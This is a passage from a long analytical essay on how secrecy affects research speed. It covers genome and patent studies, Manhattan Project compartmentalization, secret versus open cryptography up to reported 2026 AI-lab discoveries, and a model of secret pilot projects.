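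Williams's own study concerns the race to sequence the human genome. A public project posted every gene it sequenced on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, stopped work in 2001 with an incomplete draft and controlled the genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at Celera's data, but firms paid large fees for it and had to negotiate a licence for any product based on it. By 2003 the public project had sequenced those genes again, which ended Celera's control.

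Celera's terms covered 1,682 genes for up to two years, and the effect was still visible in 2009. Those genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent of them were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with, so Williams also compared the same genes before and after they became free, and compared Celera genes that the public project reached early with those it reached late. The second comparison is nearly as good as random assignment, because how promising a gene had looked did not predict when the public project reached it. Across all her tests, Williams estimates the reduction in later research and products at about 20 to 30 percent.

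Celera's data were in plain view, so the study is better evidence about friction, meaning fees, negotiations and forms, than about secrecy. A security system creates a lot of friction even for people with the right clearance, and in this study the effects of just two years of it were still visible six years after it ended. The comparison also leaves out a possible benefit. The public project had planned to finish in 2005, and moved its target to 2003 after Celera entered the race. If competition caused the change, the whole genome arrived sooner because a company expected to profit from restricting part of it.

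### What patents teach, and what people teach

Finally, Gross mentions three studies of openness in ordinary peacetime patenting. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger studied libraries that gave the public access to patent documents; Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu studied a rule change that made the Patent Office publish applications sooner; and de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri studied modern secrecy orders. According to Gross, these studies find that disclosure increases local patenting, citations and licensing.

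Some legal scholars doubt that patents teach anybody much, because lawyers draft them to reveal as little as possible, inventors have legal reasons to avoid reading them, and much of their content is available elsewhere. In support of this, the 2019 version of Gross's paper cites a 1969 National Academy of Sciences report, which estimated that about 80 percent of the communication researchers use in their work reaches them informally, from other researchers, before publication. The figure is old and round, but if it is roughly right, a secret programme that reads every published document still misses most of what its open rivals hear. The wartime orders Gross studied are more informative on this point than the peacetime studies, because they banned conversation as well as publication.

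### The missing measurement

None of these economists measured how fast a secret programme works. In the wartime patent data, the people who lost out were mostly other firms, which could not build on inventions kept secret from them. In the studies of mice and genes, they were later researchers who faced fees or paperwork. Only the study of the First World War measured the output of the isolated people, and they were university scientists who could still publish at home and talk freely to anyone on their own side of the war.

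The gap is hard to fill because economists measure research through patents, papers and citations, and a secret programme produces few of these until long after the work is done. The evidence on contractors comes closest, but Gross can only measure how later inventors used the contractors' patents. A radar laboratory that took twice as long as it needed to build something could still produce a patent that was widely cited after 1947.

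The percentages also can't be converted directly into delays. If secrecy makes an invention 15 percent less likely to attract follow-on work, a 20-month project will not necessarily take 23 months. A project can lose some useful outside ideas and still finish on time if it has other ways to reach the same result. It could also stop altogether for lack of one essential idea.

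## Did compartmentalization slow the Manhattan Project?

Nobody has measured the speed of a secret programme, so people argue from cases, most often the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves took charge of it in September 1942. The project tested its first bomb less than three years later, in July 1945, even though most of its workers did not know what they were making. Either compartmentalization did little harm, or the project could have been even faster without it.

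### How Groves divided the work

Groves split the project by site and by task. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, from the much more common uranium-238. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, an artificial element that also works in a bomb. A laboratory in Chicago had helped develop those reactors. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

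Groves feared that an enemy would piece the secret together from scraps of information. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information* (2025), a blog post, quotes the rules for the press from Groves's memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. Under those rules, newspapers were to print nothing vital and nothing that drew attention to the project. Groves worried most about publications that an enemy agent or a well-informed scientist might read. Compartmentalization served a similar purpose inside the project. Groves also argued in the memoir that it made the project more efficient, because people who knew only their own task would get on with it, a rule the museum words as "Stick to your knitting!"

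Los Alamos was the exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists needed weekly seminars and other exchanges to solve hard problems, and senior scientists could talk fairly freely inside the fence. Feynman, who had only just finished his doctorate, describes this openness in *Los Alamos From Below*. When he arrived, a colleague explained everything the theorists had worked out about the bomb so far. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, came to Feynman's office to try out ideas on somebody who would argue. The famous physicist Niels Bohr later did the same, because the others were too polite to tell him when an idea was crazy.

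So some of the project's hardest research took place where internal secrecy was weakest. That openness also left the project more exposed to spies. Klaus Fuchs, one of Feynman's friends in the dormitory, was spying for the Soviet Union and carried secrets to Santa Fe in a car that Feynman once borrowed.

People bent the rules elsewhere too. A colleague at Princeton told Feynman about the bomb before Feynman had agreed to work on it. Feynman then visited the groups in Chicago and asked each one to explain its problem in detail. While there, he suggested an approach that solved in half an hour something a group had worked on for three months. This is Feynman's own story, and it flatters him, so he may have exaggerated the numbers. But it means that the Manhattan Project was a test of compartmentalization with quite a few exceptions.

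### Szilard's 18 months

Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, told a Senate committee on December 10, 1945, that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months. He said that scientists in separate compartments could not put "2 and 2" together, according to Leviero's newspaper report of the hearing, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. The Associated Press reported that when a senator asked about the delay, Szilard replied that the bomb could have been ready in about the spring of 1944, "according to my best guess".

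Szilard's main example was the realization that the United States could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists, who did not work in compartments, reached this conclusion and passed it to the American government in mid-1941. Szilard thought Americans could have reached it in the fall of 1940. In that case, he said, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe in June 1944.

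This example accounts for only about nine of his 18 months, from the fall of 1940 to the middle of 1941. Without that delay, the first bombs would have been ready in about November 1944, assuming the later work took as long as it really did. The newspaper reports don't explain the other nine months.

It is also unclear whether compartmentalization caused the American delay. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, says that for two years the American programme did not consider a uranium-235 bomb that works with fast neutrons, the only kind that explodes properly, until the British explained it. But Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, says that physicists already knew by 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons, and were stuck because they had no enriched uranium to test. This shortage plausibly explains part of the delay, but probably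 not all of it, because the British were ahead on theory.

Szilard had reasons to give a high figure. He was speaking to senators working out a national policy on atomic energy, and he wanted less secrecy in it. He and Groves were also on terrible terms. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a biography from the US Department of Energy, describes Groves's suspicion of him. In *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* (Groves, 1945), Groves asked a British official who had once employed Szilard at Oxford for help building a case against him. The official replied that Szilard had always had "a bee in his bonnet" about the bomb's international implications.

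However, Szilard supported some kinds of secrecy. Ord recounts that in early 1939 Szilard tried to persuade physicists in New York and Paris not to publish their work on chain reactions. His complaint in 1945 was about secrecy within the project, and few people had seen more of its effects.

Szilard's wartime papers are better evidence than his testimony, because he wrote them before anyone was assigning credit or blame. In three of them, he complained about management. In a draft memo to Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, Szilard (1942) attributed the slow progress to the "diffusion of responsibility" among organizations, and perhaps to a lesser extent to the general attitude toward creative scientists. In another memo, he complained about a shortage of uranium metal. Nobody had clear authority to deal with the suppliers, and existing electrical equipment could produce no more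 than 125 pounds a day. In March, Szilard (1944) complained that orders to concentrate on one reactor design had stopped anyone from checking whether a possible coolant for another design would damage the metal around it.

Secrecy does come up. The 1942 draft mentions that Szilard was not allowed to discuss one method of setting off a bomb with his old friends Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, although he had proposed the method himself. He also gave Compton a separate memo about secrecy that September. And in a draft letter from January 1942 he noted that neither he nor Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter on chain reactions, had clearance for the uranium work as a whole. Groves had not yet arrived, so some of the compartments that Szilard resented were older than the army's project. (Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, was writing about scientists' clearances the next month,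 in a letter reproduced by Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*.)

Szilard's testimony makes it quite believable that compartmentalization slowed the project. But his figure of 18 months was a guess, he was angry when he made it, and three years earlier he had blamed the delay mostly on something else.

### Three years of slow committees

Poor management and a lack of resources caused most of the American delay before 1942. President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, and Ord writes that the work then spent three years under a badly run committee with few resources. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account from 1945, describes a first report that made eight recommendations, some of which nobody ever carried out. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in those three years and $1.8 billion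 in the next three.

The committee was slow even when the British gave it the answer. They sent over the report with their conclusions and heard nothing. Eventually Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why. He discovered that the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, had filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. This is a serious problem for Szilard's argument, since it suggests that reaching the right conclusion earlier would not have been enough. Secrecy may have played some part, because need-to-know rules make it easy for one inattentive official to hold up a document. But Briggs's colleagues on the committee presumably needed to know, so the rules would not have stopped him from showing them the report.

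Smyth, a Princeton physicist, recalls asking the committee whether electromagnets could separate uranium on a large scale and being told that somebody had looked into it and found it impossible. In October 1941 he ran into Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who invented the cyclotron, and they agreed that it might work after all. By December 6 Lawrence could collect a millionth of a gram of uranium-235 an hour. The electromagnetic process eventually took up a quarter of the Manhattan Project's budget. A chance conversation between physicists at different universities had revived it, and Groves's travel rules later made such conversations less likely.

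When Groves took over in 1942, strong management replaced weak management, the budget multiplied and secrecy tightened. The project then sped up enormously, but because these changes came so close together, comparing the work before and after 1942 cannot show how secrecy affected its speed.

### The computing group

Feynman told a more specific story of harm. Los Alamos used IBM punched-card machines to simulate how a plutonium bomb would behave. One machine added, another multiplied, and operators carried decks of cards between them. Many of the operators were young soldiers whom the army had picked for their technical ability and sent to Los Alamos without telling them anything. They punched numbers without knowing what they meant, and according to Feynman they finished three problems in nine months.

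Feynman, who had just taken over the group, wanted to tell the operators what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers, and Feynman gave a lecture. The operators were thrilled to learn that they were helping to fight the war. They started working at night without supervision and inventing better methods, and in the next three months they did nine problems, which was nine times their old rate.

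Feynman told this story decades later and for laughs, but laboratory history supports his numbers. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, found that the group had been running less than one simulation a month, then ran 12 in the four months from April to July 1945.

It is harder to say how much the lecture had to do with it. Several other things had changed:

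- In November 1944 the group started using custom-built machines that could multiply three numbers at once, and some of them could also divide.
- In January 1945 Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel, who had become so fascinated by the machines that he neglected the group to make them print tables nobody needed.
- The group learned to run up to three problems at once, with cards of a different color for each, so that fewer machines stood idle.

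Archer attributes a major part of the speedup to running problems in parallel, which raised the number of problems finished each month but did not shorten the wait for any one of them. The timing also doesn't settle whether the lecture sped up the work. Archer says the lecture was probably in April 1945, just before output jumped, but he seems to infer that date partly from the group having finished nothing in March. His source for the lecture's effect on morale is Feynman.

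The most convincing part of Feynman's story is a trick the operators invented. When they found a mistake, they used to run the whole deck again. Then they noticed that a wrong number on one card affected only the neighboring cards in the next cycle, and a few more in the cycle after that. So they took about ten cards from around the mistake, ran this small deck quickly until it caught up with the main one, and swapped the corrected cards in. People who thought they were punching meaningless numbers would have been unlikely to come up with that. Even if the lecture only doubled the group's output, it did so with very little effort and without telling anyone outside the laboratory.

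Secrecy toward outsiders delayed the same group very little. IBM did not know where its machines were going, so it could not send anyone to assemble them. The army had drafted one of IBM's best repairmen and assigned him to Los Alamos. The machines arrived three days before he did, and Feynman and two colleagues had assembled most of them by the time he came.

But this was a group of about 20 operators, in a project that at its peak employed around one in every thousand Americans. Nobody has shown that the slow months delayed the bomb, though faster simulations surely helped the designers.

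### The danger at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge, senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how a bomb worked, and the workers below them did not know even that. Staff kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, although Los Alamos sent them instructions. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go to Oak Ridge and see for himself. The army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place, but then allowed the visit.

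At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium dissolved in water, and asked if they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. They did. Army officers had worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needs, and thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium. Feynman recalled that a chain reaction in water needs perhaps a hundredth as much material. Such a reaction could have killed the people nearby with radiation, though it would not have exploded like a bomb.

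Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger. Feynman found it was even worse than Segrè had reported, because workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall. The local colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied, in words Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how it worked. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Engineers at Oak Ridge then set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

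Feynman is again both the source of the details and the hero of the story, but the Nuclear Museum and the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* both confirm that he went to Oak Ridge to help with safety. The story is strong evidence that compartments can hide a problem from everybody who could recognize it. It is weaker evidence of delay, because Segrè noticed in time. The bad measurements and the redesign must have caused some delay, though Feynman doesn't say how much. A fatal accident might have set the project back months.

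### Factories set much of the pace

People who think that compartmentalization made little difference can point out that research was only part of the job. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, writes that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial, but only one of many critical components. Most of the money went elsewhere. Ord puts the cost of separating uranium at about 60 percent of the whole budget. The largest method, gaseous diffusion, took 27 percent, and 89 percent of that went on building the plant, so the construction of one plant used almost a quarter of the project's money. Sharing scientific information with the construction workers would not have sped up their work.

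Groves also spent money to avoid depending on any one idea. The project pursued several ways of separating uranium, and developed uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel. The two kinds of bomb needed quite different methods, and the uranium route cost about three times as much, yet the project finished its first uranium bomb and its first plutonium bomb within three days of each other. A team that has shut itself off from criticism is more likely to choose a bad approach, but this matters less if it is also pursuing the alternatives.

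Secrecy can slow research without delaying the bomb when building the factories takes longer than the research. Suppose that a uranium plant takes 30 months to build, and that designing the bomb would take 20 months without secrecy. If secrecy makes the design work take 50 percent longer, the designers finish in month 30, just as the plant delivers its uranium. Secrecy has added ten months to the research but hasn't delayed the bomb. If the plant had taken only 20 months, the same secrecy would have delayed the bomb by ten months.

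In practice, research and construction overlapped. Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium gas through a barrier full of tiny holes, which the lighter atoms get through slightly more easily. For a long time, nobody could make a barrier that worked. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, Groves recalls a period when all he could have told his superiors was that things were going badly. This was a research problem in the middle of a construction project, and more outside advice might well have helped.

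### Why the success proves little

The bomb is still poor evidence that secrecy does no harm, because open science had already made the main discoveries. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938 and published it almost immediately. According to Ord, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie each saw that a chain reaction might be possible within about a week of the news becoming public. In April 1939, the journal *Nature* published one of the papers that Szilard had tried to stop, in which Joliot-Curie's team reported that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

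Physicists then began to hold back their results, but the small groups at Columbia, Princeton and Chicago still conferred constantly. Smyth judged that by the end of 1941 they almost completely understood the theory of chain reactions with slow neutrons. They were still unsure of the exact numbers and whether the technology would work. Much difficult research remained, especially on how to make plutonium implode, but Feynman thought the work at Los Alamos was "not much science" and mostly engineering. In December 1945 Alan Valentine, the president of the University of Rochester, said that the leading war scientists were the first to admit that they had been using up the capital of earlier basic research. A short project can rely on earlier discoveries, but a secret programme that had to make its own basic discoveries for decades would be a much harder test.

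Secrecy also cut the project off from few outside experts, because the project had recruited so many of them. Gosling writes that Britain sent scientists to all its sites, and Fermi, Bohr and the mathematician John von Neumann all came to Los Alamos to work or advise. Few governments could recruit so widely without a world war.

Above all, nobody ran an open version of the project. Ord calls the bomb something of a natural experiment because all five major powers of the war tried to build one, but all five programmes were secret. They differed much more in money and safety from attack than in secrecy. The Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943, Japan ran short of materials, and Britain could not afford a full programme while it was fighting for survival. The comparison shows that a rich country beyond the range of enemy bombers could beat poorer ones, which would probably have been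 true even if all five had published everything.

Ord's history does contain hints of what more openness might have changed. The Americans realized only very late in the war that their separation methods worked best at different stages of purification, so they could get much more uranium by feeding the output of one plant into the next. Teams that shared their results would probably have seen this sooner. The project also gave up on centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got them to work with fairly minor changes, all based on existing engineering, and they were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then only tinkered with it. An outside engineer might have pointed this out if allowed to see the design.

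## How did secret cryptography get ahead of open research, and did the lead last?

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is a fairer test than the Manhattan Project, which had no open counterpart. Open researchers eventually solved some of the same problems as secret ones, and we can compare the dates now that the secret work has become public. In two famous cases, the secret researchers were years ahead.

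### Encryption without a shared key

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, worried about the cost of supplying keys to the armed forces, and James Ellis, who worked there, began to wonder whether the sender and receiver needed to share one. In a 1987 account, Ellis credited the idea to a wartime Bell Telephone report. The report suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line and then subtract it from the recording. An eavesdropper would hear garbled speech, and the caller would not need to know any secret.

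In January 1970 Ellis proved in an internal report that text could in principle be encrypted in a similar way. The receiver would publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them, a method known as public-key encryption. But Ellis could not find a practical way to do it.

Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a method for public-key encryption in November 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while working out the primes from their product is extremely hard. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found almost the same method, now called RSA after them, at MIT in 1977.

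A toy version of RSA uses the primes 3 and 11. The receiver publishes their product, 33, and the power 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. To find the 7, the receiver used the primes: (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Anybody can split 33 into its primes, but real systems use products hundreds of digits long. (In Cocks's version, the public power is the product itself.)

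Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, worked out how two people can agree on a secret key while others listen. Each person combines a private number with a public one and sends the result to the other person. Each then combines the result they receive with their private number, and both end up with the same key. An eavesdropper who saw both results would find the key very hard to calculate. Diffie and Hellman published this method in *New Directions in Cryptography* in November 1976. GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

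### An attack kept quiet for 16 years

The second case is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977 to protect unclassified data. IBM designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

Differential cryptanalysis is a way to attack such a cipher. The attacker has many pairs of messages encrypted, with the same small difference between the messages in every pair, and compares the encrypted versions. With an ideal cipher, the differences between the encrypted versions would be random. If some differences turn up too often, the attacker can use them to learn about the key.

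Biham and Shamir published this attack in 1990. It worked well against several other ciphers, but DES resisted it suspiciously well. Their best attack on the full cipher needed 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) chosen messages, and small changes to the cipher's internal tables made DES much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of DES's designers at IBM, said the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had built the tables to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept its reasoning secret because publishing it would have revealed the attack, which would work on many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

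| Idea | Secret side | Open side | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Almost 7 years |
| A working method based on primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key while others listen | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |
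| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The three-month figure somewhat understates Williamson's lead, because he had described a clumsier method in January 1974 and took a long time to write up the better one.

### Why the secret side was ahead

Hardly anybody outside government was researching cryptography before the mid-1970s, and Diffie spent months driving around the United States looking for people who knew something about it. He met Hellman in 1974, and within three years a handful of academics had found everything in the first three rows of the table. So GCHQ's lead on public-key encryption came mostly from starting earlier, and it is poor evidence that secret research was faster.

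The work also required few resources. According to Simon Singh's *The Code Book* (1999), Cocks, a mathematician, needed about half an hour. He was at home, where he wasn't allowed to write anything down, so he had to keep the method in his head until the next morning. Somebody who needs a thousand experiments to find out what works cannot work like that.

Finally, the state employed most of the specialists, as it had during the Manhattan Project, so isolation from outside researchers did little to slow the work. GCHQ also seems to have been fairly relaxed about internal secrecy in this case. Cocks heard about Ellis's problem soon after he arrived, because a colleague mentioned it as a curiosity. A strict need-to-know rule could easily have kept it from a new recruit with no assignment in that area, and Ellis's idea might have gone undeveloped for longer.

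The NSA and GCHQ also had the advantage of expert criticism from inside. Both agencies make and break codes, so their designers worked in the same organization as expert codebreakers. Few secret programmes have internal critics like these.

### What GCHQ missed

GCHQ did very little with its discovery. The computers of the time were slow, and Williamson admitted in his 1976 paper that he had come to doubt the whole theory, because he could not prove that it was secure. Nobody has a complete proof today either. People trust a cipher mainly because many capable attackers have tried to break it and failed, and GCHQ could offer only as many attackers as it had cleared. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, credits much of the strength of modern cryptography to decades of open research and attack. (She is a Turing Award winner, and also a co-founder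 of a company that sells encryption products.)

Public-key encryption was also far less valuable to GCHQ's customers than to online businesses. An army can send keys down its chain of command, at some expense, but a shopper and an online shop have had no chance to exchange keys beforehand. Companies built public-key encryption into web browsers in the 1990s, and it spread across commerce. Diffie and Hellman also saw that a public-key system could produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and now protect nearly every software update. GCHQ's papers from the 1970s do not describe such signatures.

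Joseph and Poznansky count only innovations in use, so by their standard it is hard to say that GCHQ was ever ahead. The NSA built public-key methods into secure telephones in the 1980s, but the idea had been public for about a decade by then.

The secrecy around DES caused different problems. The NSA had influenced the design and would not explain it, so critics suspected for years that the agency had planted a weakness in the tables. The tables actually made the cipher stronger. Designers elsewhere did not know about the attack, and in 1987 the Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL that Biham and Shamir's method broke easily. Keeping the attack secret preserved an American advantage, as intended, but it also left anyone who used FEAL exposed.

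### A shrinking lead

The gap seems to have narrowed in the 1990s. In 1993 the US government published SHA, an NSA algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file. The NSA soon withdrew it, and in 1995 a corrected version came out with one small change to fix a flaw that the agency did not describe. Two French researchers, Chabaud and Joux, published an attack on the original in 1998, so the NSA's lead in this case was only a few years.

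Open researchers also found things that the secret side may have missed. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which worked better against DES than differential cryptanalysis did. The designers had not optimized the cipher against it, either because they did not know about it or because they knew and did not mind.

The government held a public competition to replace DES, and in 2001 it adopted AES, a cipher designed by two Belgians. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for protecting top secret information, so the agency very likely thought that open researchers could judge a cipher properly.

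Still, secret cryptography remained ahead of open research in at least one area. In 2012 researchers analyzed Flame, spyware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, and found that its makers had forged a Microsoft signature using an unpublished method. The method was a variation on a known attack, so the lead was smaller than the one on DES, but outsiders learned of it only because someone discovered the spyware.

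### The discoveries of 2026

In 2026, the important secret results came from companies. Two sets of discoveries became public in the same week, and some early coverage confused the two.

Anthropic published the first set, four papers on lattices, on November 30. Lattices are grid-like mathematical structures used in several post-quantum systems, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of outside cryptographers, describes its importance as theoretical. If engineers kept enlarging the keys of two current standards, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. At the key sizes now in use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which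 are already impractical. According to Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic said that the results lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice, while its other three papers raised its confidence in another type.

The other discoveries affect encryption that people use now. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (reported by Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The agencies did not name the affected systems, but Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted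 in Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Elliptic-curve systems mostly descend from the Diffie-Hellman method, so the weaknesses may lie in the same family of ideas that Cocks and Williamson found at GCHQ. However, the NSA still allows larger RSA keys as a stopgap, which suggests that it does not consider RSA completely broken.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates. They now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years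 ahead of schedule.

The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in Axios that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA, which examines some models before release, was alarmed, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. One worry was that China might steal it.

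The pause request is known only from this report, which names no sources for it, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a request, but they cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a polite objection to a pause. Goldwasser supports care over what to disclose but considers that separate from slowing the research.

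The government had tried to restrain outside cryptographers before. In 1978 it put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and lifted it after an outcry. In the early 1980s some researchers agreed to send the NSA their papers for voluntary review before publication. Those disputes were about publishing, whereas asking companies not to do the research at all went further, a sign of how seriously officials took the results.

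### Did the NSA already know?

If the Axios report is right, commercial labs produced results in the NSA's own specialty that the government wanted to restrain. The NSA's behavior is consistent with two quite different explanations, so it doesn't establish that the companies have overtaken the agency.

The companies' discoveries may have been new to the NSA. In that case, it would want to warn operators and keep the methods from China while the operators replaced their systems. Alternatively, the NSA may have known about the weaknesses for years and perhaps used them against foreign targets. It would still want to issue a warning once two companies had found weaknesses of this kind, because others might soon find them too. It would also want the companies to stop before they found more. The warning and the request are therefore weak evidence of whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses.

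The best hint about whether the discovery surprised the NSA comes from Britain. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The two countries share a lot of cryptographic work, so if the NSA had known for years, somebody at GCHQ would quite possibly have known too. His remark therefore makes it somewhat more likely that the NSA was surprised. But Whitehouse may only have meant that the discovery was new to the public or to his own agency, and he referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. If the NSA had already known, it would also have had little reason to correct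 him.

The NSA's timetable for adopting quantum-resistant encryption is weak evidence of whether the agency still leads open research. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, noted that the agency's rules already required new national security systems to use such encryption from January 1, 2027. An agency that knew of a hidden weakness in existing encryption would want such a deadline, but the fear of quantum computers is enough to explain it.

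Diffie and Hellman appeared to have invented public-key cryptography in 1976, and the public did not learn for 21 years that others had invented it earlier in secret. It could take as long to learn whether anyone made the 2026 discoveries earlier in secret.

Even if the NSA was first, the conditions that once protected its lead have weakened. Its rivals now include wealthy companies with their own specialists, and these companies told officials that further progress depended partly on computing power. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, but two of them reached results of this kind separately, so a third group presumably could too. A pause among American companies would not stop a group elsewhere.

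Meanwhile, the companies now face some of the old drawbacks of secrecy. Anthropic gave outside cryptographers its lattice results on November 16, and two weeks later they could explain in public what the attack did and why current systems were safe from it. No outside group has been able to do the same for the withheld weaknesses. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how bad the threat was while cryptocurrency prices plunged. Publishing an attack on systems still in use could do far more harm than a week of confusion, so the companies had good reason to withhold the details. But engineers have to act without them. Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, and other organizations must decide what to replace first without knowing exactly what is wrong.

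## When has secrecy helped research, and when has it hidden failure?

So far, secrecy has mostly looked like a price that governments pay to keep rivals in the dark. Joseph and Poznansky argue that it can also help the research itself, because it lets people try ideas that their bosses would have to turn down. They point out that American security agencies discourage their staff from sharing information, yet came up with the reconnaissance satellite and the lithium-iodine battery. (These agencies also tried to turn cats into listening devices.)

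### Why a manager might prefer not to know

In Joseph and Poznansky's model, a researcher with an unproven idea runs tests or builds a prototype in the pilot stage. In the approval stage, a manager looks at the results and decides whether to put the idea into use.

Either stage can get the researcher and the manager into trouble. A pilot may look like a waste of public money or break the rules on human experiments, and a finished device may cause an accident or provoke another country. Whoever authorizes a stage bears the full consequences, while the other bears only a fraction of them. In an open agency, the researcher needs the manager's permission for a pilot, so the manager bears the full consequences. In a secret agency, the researcher can run the pilot without telling the manager, but then bears them instead.

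In simplified symbols, let *p* be the chance that the pilot goes well enough to convince the manager, and *V* the expected value of the idea if it does. *K* is the full cost of the pilot, *C* is the full cost of putting the idea into use, and *s* is the fraction that falls on the person who did not make the decision. If both people care equally about the costs:

- The manager approves an open pilot only if *p* × (*V* − *C*) is greater than *K*.
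- The researcher runs a secret pilot if *p* × (*V* − *sC*) is greater than *K*.
- The manager gains from a secret pilot if *p* × (*V* − *C*) is greater than *sK*.

Suppose the pilot has a one-in-five chance of success, and a successful idea is worth 100. The pilot costs 15, putting the idea into use costs 40, and *s* is a quarter. Nobody would use the idea untested.

If the manager authorizes the pilot, the expected gain is 0.2 × (100 − 40) = 12. The pilot costs 15, so the manager refuses. A researcher who works in secret wants the same things but can count on the manager to bear most of the later cost. The researcher therefore expects to gain 0.2 × (100 − 10) = 18 and goes ahead.

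The manager does best of all. The expected gain is still 12, but the manager's share of the pilot's cost is only 3.75, which leaves 8.25. A manager who asked what was going on would have to either stop the pilot and gain nothing, or take responsibility for it and lose 3. So the manager is better off not asking, even if finding out would be free.

With these numbers, secrecy changes the outcome only for pilots that cost between 12 and 18. The manager would openly approve anything cheaper, and the researcher would not attempt anything more expensive. If each person bore the full cost of what the other decided (*s* = 1), both limits would be 12 and secrecy would make no difference. The benefit of secrecy therefore depends on managers escaping some of the blame for what their staff do.

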